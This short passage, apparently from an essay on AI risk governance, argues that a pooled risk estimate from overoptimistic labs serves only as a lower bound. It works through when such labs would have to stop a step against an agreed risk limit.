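If every lab is too optimistic, then apart from random error, an average can't be closer to the truth than the least optimistic lab's estimate. But the labs could still use the pooled estimate as a rough lower bound on the risk. If it came out at 3% and the agreed limit was 2%, they should stop, because the true risk is probably even higher. If it came out at 1%, they could not conclude that the step was safe enough. If they knew that optimism had lowered their estimate of the odds by at most a factor of five, they would need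 a pooled estimate below about 0.4%, with a further margin for random error. The evidence for that factor would have to come from outside the pool.
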